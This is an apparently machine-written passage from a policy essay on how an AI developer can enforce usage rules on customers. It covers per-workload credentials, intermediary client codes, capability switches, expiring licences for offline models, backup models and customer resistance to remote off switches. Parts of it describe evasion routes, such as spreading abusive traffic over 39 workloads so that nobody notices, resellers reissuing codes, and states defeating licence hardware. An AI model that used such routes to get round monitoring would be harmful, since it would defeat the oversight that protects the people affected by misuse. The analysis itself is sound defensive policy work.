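That should work well when a criminal has stolen a company's credentials or one employee is misusing Claude, since the company wants to catch them too. It would work badly for an insurer whose managers approved the secret scoring of policyholders, because those managers could choose who reviews the alerts. The independent auditor in the Dutch insurer's contract would help here, since the auditor could read the logs without showing them to Anthropic.

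A developer can also monitor the number of requests, their timing and the tools they use without reading any prompts. This can show that a small workload has suddenly grown or started acting automatically, but not whether a summary of someone's social media posts will affect an insurance claim. Even this monitoring may raise legal questions. Ansari argues that checking individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unclear how much of it privacy laws allow.

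### Separate credentials for each workload

The simplest way to make a suspension less disruptive is to give each workload its own credential. If a customer has 40 workloads making a million calls a day, and one abusive workload makes 2% of them, the developer can revoke that workload's credential and stop its 20,000 daily calls without interrupting the other 39.

| How the workloads share credentials | Calls stopped each day | Share of all calls | Legitimate calls stopped for each abusive call |
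|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for all 40 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 49 |
| Eight credentials, each for five workloads | About 120,500 | 12% | 5 |
| One credential for each workload | 20,000 | 2% | 0 |

A customer that finds 40 credentials too much trouble can still avoid most of the unnecessary damage by going from one to eight. The number of calls can be a poor measure of harm, though. If the suspended workload checks the identity of every caller and ten other workloads rely on its answers, suspending 2% of the calls could stop a quarter of the customer's systems. The customer should tell the developer about such connections before a dispute.

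A dishonest customer might move the abuse to its other workloads. Moving all 20,000 calls to one of them would raise that workload's traffic by about 80%, which the developer could easily notice. Spreading them over all 39 would raise each one's traffic by only about 2%, which nobody would notice from the numbers alone. Separate credentials therefore work best when the developer also limits what each one can do. For example, a credential for translating letters shouldn't allow social media searches.

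A 2% suspension is also a very mild punishment. In the illustrative model, even a fully dependent customer would lose only about 0.2, compared with the 1.5 it gained from misuse. The suspension does end that gain, which may be enough for a first breach. If the customer moves the abuse, the developer needs to be able to suspend more workloads, and separate credentials let it choose which ones.

Separating their traffic may take customers some work. Bedrock, for example, lets customers divide their work into projects on one of its connections but not on its older Runtime connection, according to AWS. A customer on the older connection would need separate accounts or some other method.

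### Passing identities through intermediaries

Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals from Fable 5 but couldn't identify them, so it excluded everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that checking who logs in wouldn't have been enough. Companies had also connected the models to internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without opening an Anthropic product.

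An intermediary could attach a fixed code to each client's requests. If a client broke the rules, Anthropic could block that client's code without knowing who the client was or affecting the intermediary's other clients. But Anthropic would need a verified identity to stop the same company from returning through another intermediary, so the intermediary should check each client's identity and disclose it when there is good evidence of serious misuse.

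Suspending a reseller's client by its code depends on the reseller's honesty, because the reseller could give a valuable client a new code. The developer could ask an auditor to compare a sample of codes with the reseller's invoices. The developer would also need to make a credible threat to cut off a dishonest reseller, which may be difficult if the reseller has many innocent clients.

### Switches for single capabilities

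A developer can sometimes remove one ability and leave the rest of the model working, much as Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The customer gets a weaker answer instead of an error message, so the customer's product is less likely to stop working.

A developer could use the same method to enforce its policy. If a security company misused Claude to attack other people's networks, Anthropic could send all the company's cybersecurity requests to a model too weak to help with them. The company's accounting and customer service would continue as before. But a filter that recognises cybersecurity requests will also catch some harmless ones.

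The developer should tell the customer when it uses such a switch. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after an outcry from researchers and developers. A hidden limit is a poor way to enforce a rule, because the customer can't tell a punishment from a fault, and other customers may start to suspect that every bad answer is deliberate. A developer may have good reasons to conceal the details of an investigation for a few days, but they don't justify a permanent secret restriction.

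### Licences that expire

An expiring licence could give a developer some control over an air-gapped model. The software would stop working unless it received a new digital certificate, say every 90 days. Someone could carry the certificate in by hand, so the network wouldn't need a connection to the developer. If the customer broke the usage policy, the developer could refuse to issue the next certificate.

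Cutting off access by letting a licence expire would be slow. If the developer discovers misuse at a random time, a 90-day licence has on average 45 days left. A 30-day licence would reduce that to 15, but the customer would have to renew it 12 times a year, and each renewal would be another chance for a mistake to shut down an important system. A sensible design would give several weeks' warning and keep a basic version running for emergencies.

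A customer that can copy the weights could also defeat the licence by running them with software that doesn't check for a certificate. To prevent this, the developer could keep the weights encrypted inside special hardware that unlocks them only with a valid certificate. Ansari judges that such hardware could partly protect against a state when used to prove which model is running. A licence check would probably be no stronger, since a state can take the machines apart and spend years looking for a weakness. Expiring licences are more promising when the customer is a company that wants to keep its data offline but doesn't intend to attack its supplier's hardware.

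### A substitute that works

A suspension is much safer if the customer has recently tested another model on the same work. The customer could send the substitute copies of some real requests and compare its answers with the current model's, without using the substitute's answers. Testing 1,000 requests a week from each of the 40 workloads would add 40,000 calls to the weekly total of seven million, or about 0.6%. The customer would also need permission to send the data to the other developer, and someone to judge the answers.

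Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check their promises to customers, their data rules and any industry requirements before they move work to a different model. It also suggests looking for automatic settings that still point to a suspended model. Some systems always switch to a developer's newest model, which could have moved a company onto Fable 5 just before it became unavailable. A company can avoid this by using a fixed version for essential work and changing it only after testing.

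Not every workload needs a backup. If six of the 40 were essential and made 15% of the calls, the customer would need spare capacity for 150,000 calls a day instead of a million. It could then survive a full suspension without endangering anyone, although its other 34 workloads would stop.

### Why customers may refuse an off switch

Features that help a developer enforce its policy can make its product harder to sell. If a model has a remote off switch, a customer has to worry that the developer will use it unfairly, that a hacker will take control of it, or that a government will order the developer to use it. The order on Fable 5 gave customers outside the United States a concrete reason to worry about government orders.

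Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This was a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but the company was also admitting that it couldn't stop a military customer from breaking its usage policy.

Giving up the ability to switch the model off didn't earn the government's trust. The military turned to OpenAI, which claimed much more technical control but had accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes". This is only one case, but it suggests that a customer may care more about when a developer would use its control than about whether it has that control.

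A developer could make an off switch more acceptable by limiting its own power to use it. It could commit to suspending only the workload involved in the misuse, except in an emergency, or design the switch to work only when both the developer and an independent body approve. The second option protects against a rogue employee or a single stolen password, but it is slower, and a government may not accept any outside body that could disable its systems. If a customer refuses every form of remote control, the developer has to decide whether to sell it the model, because it will have very little power to withdraw the model later.

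If a customer has a tested substitute for the model, a cutoff is safer but also punishes the customer less. The developer can limit the second effect by requiring a substitute only for essential work, such as a hospital's emergency care, and letting the customer decide whether to arrange one for the rest.
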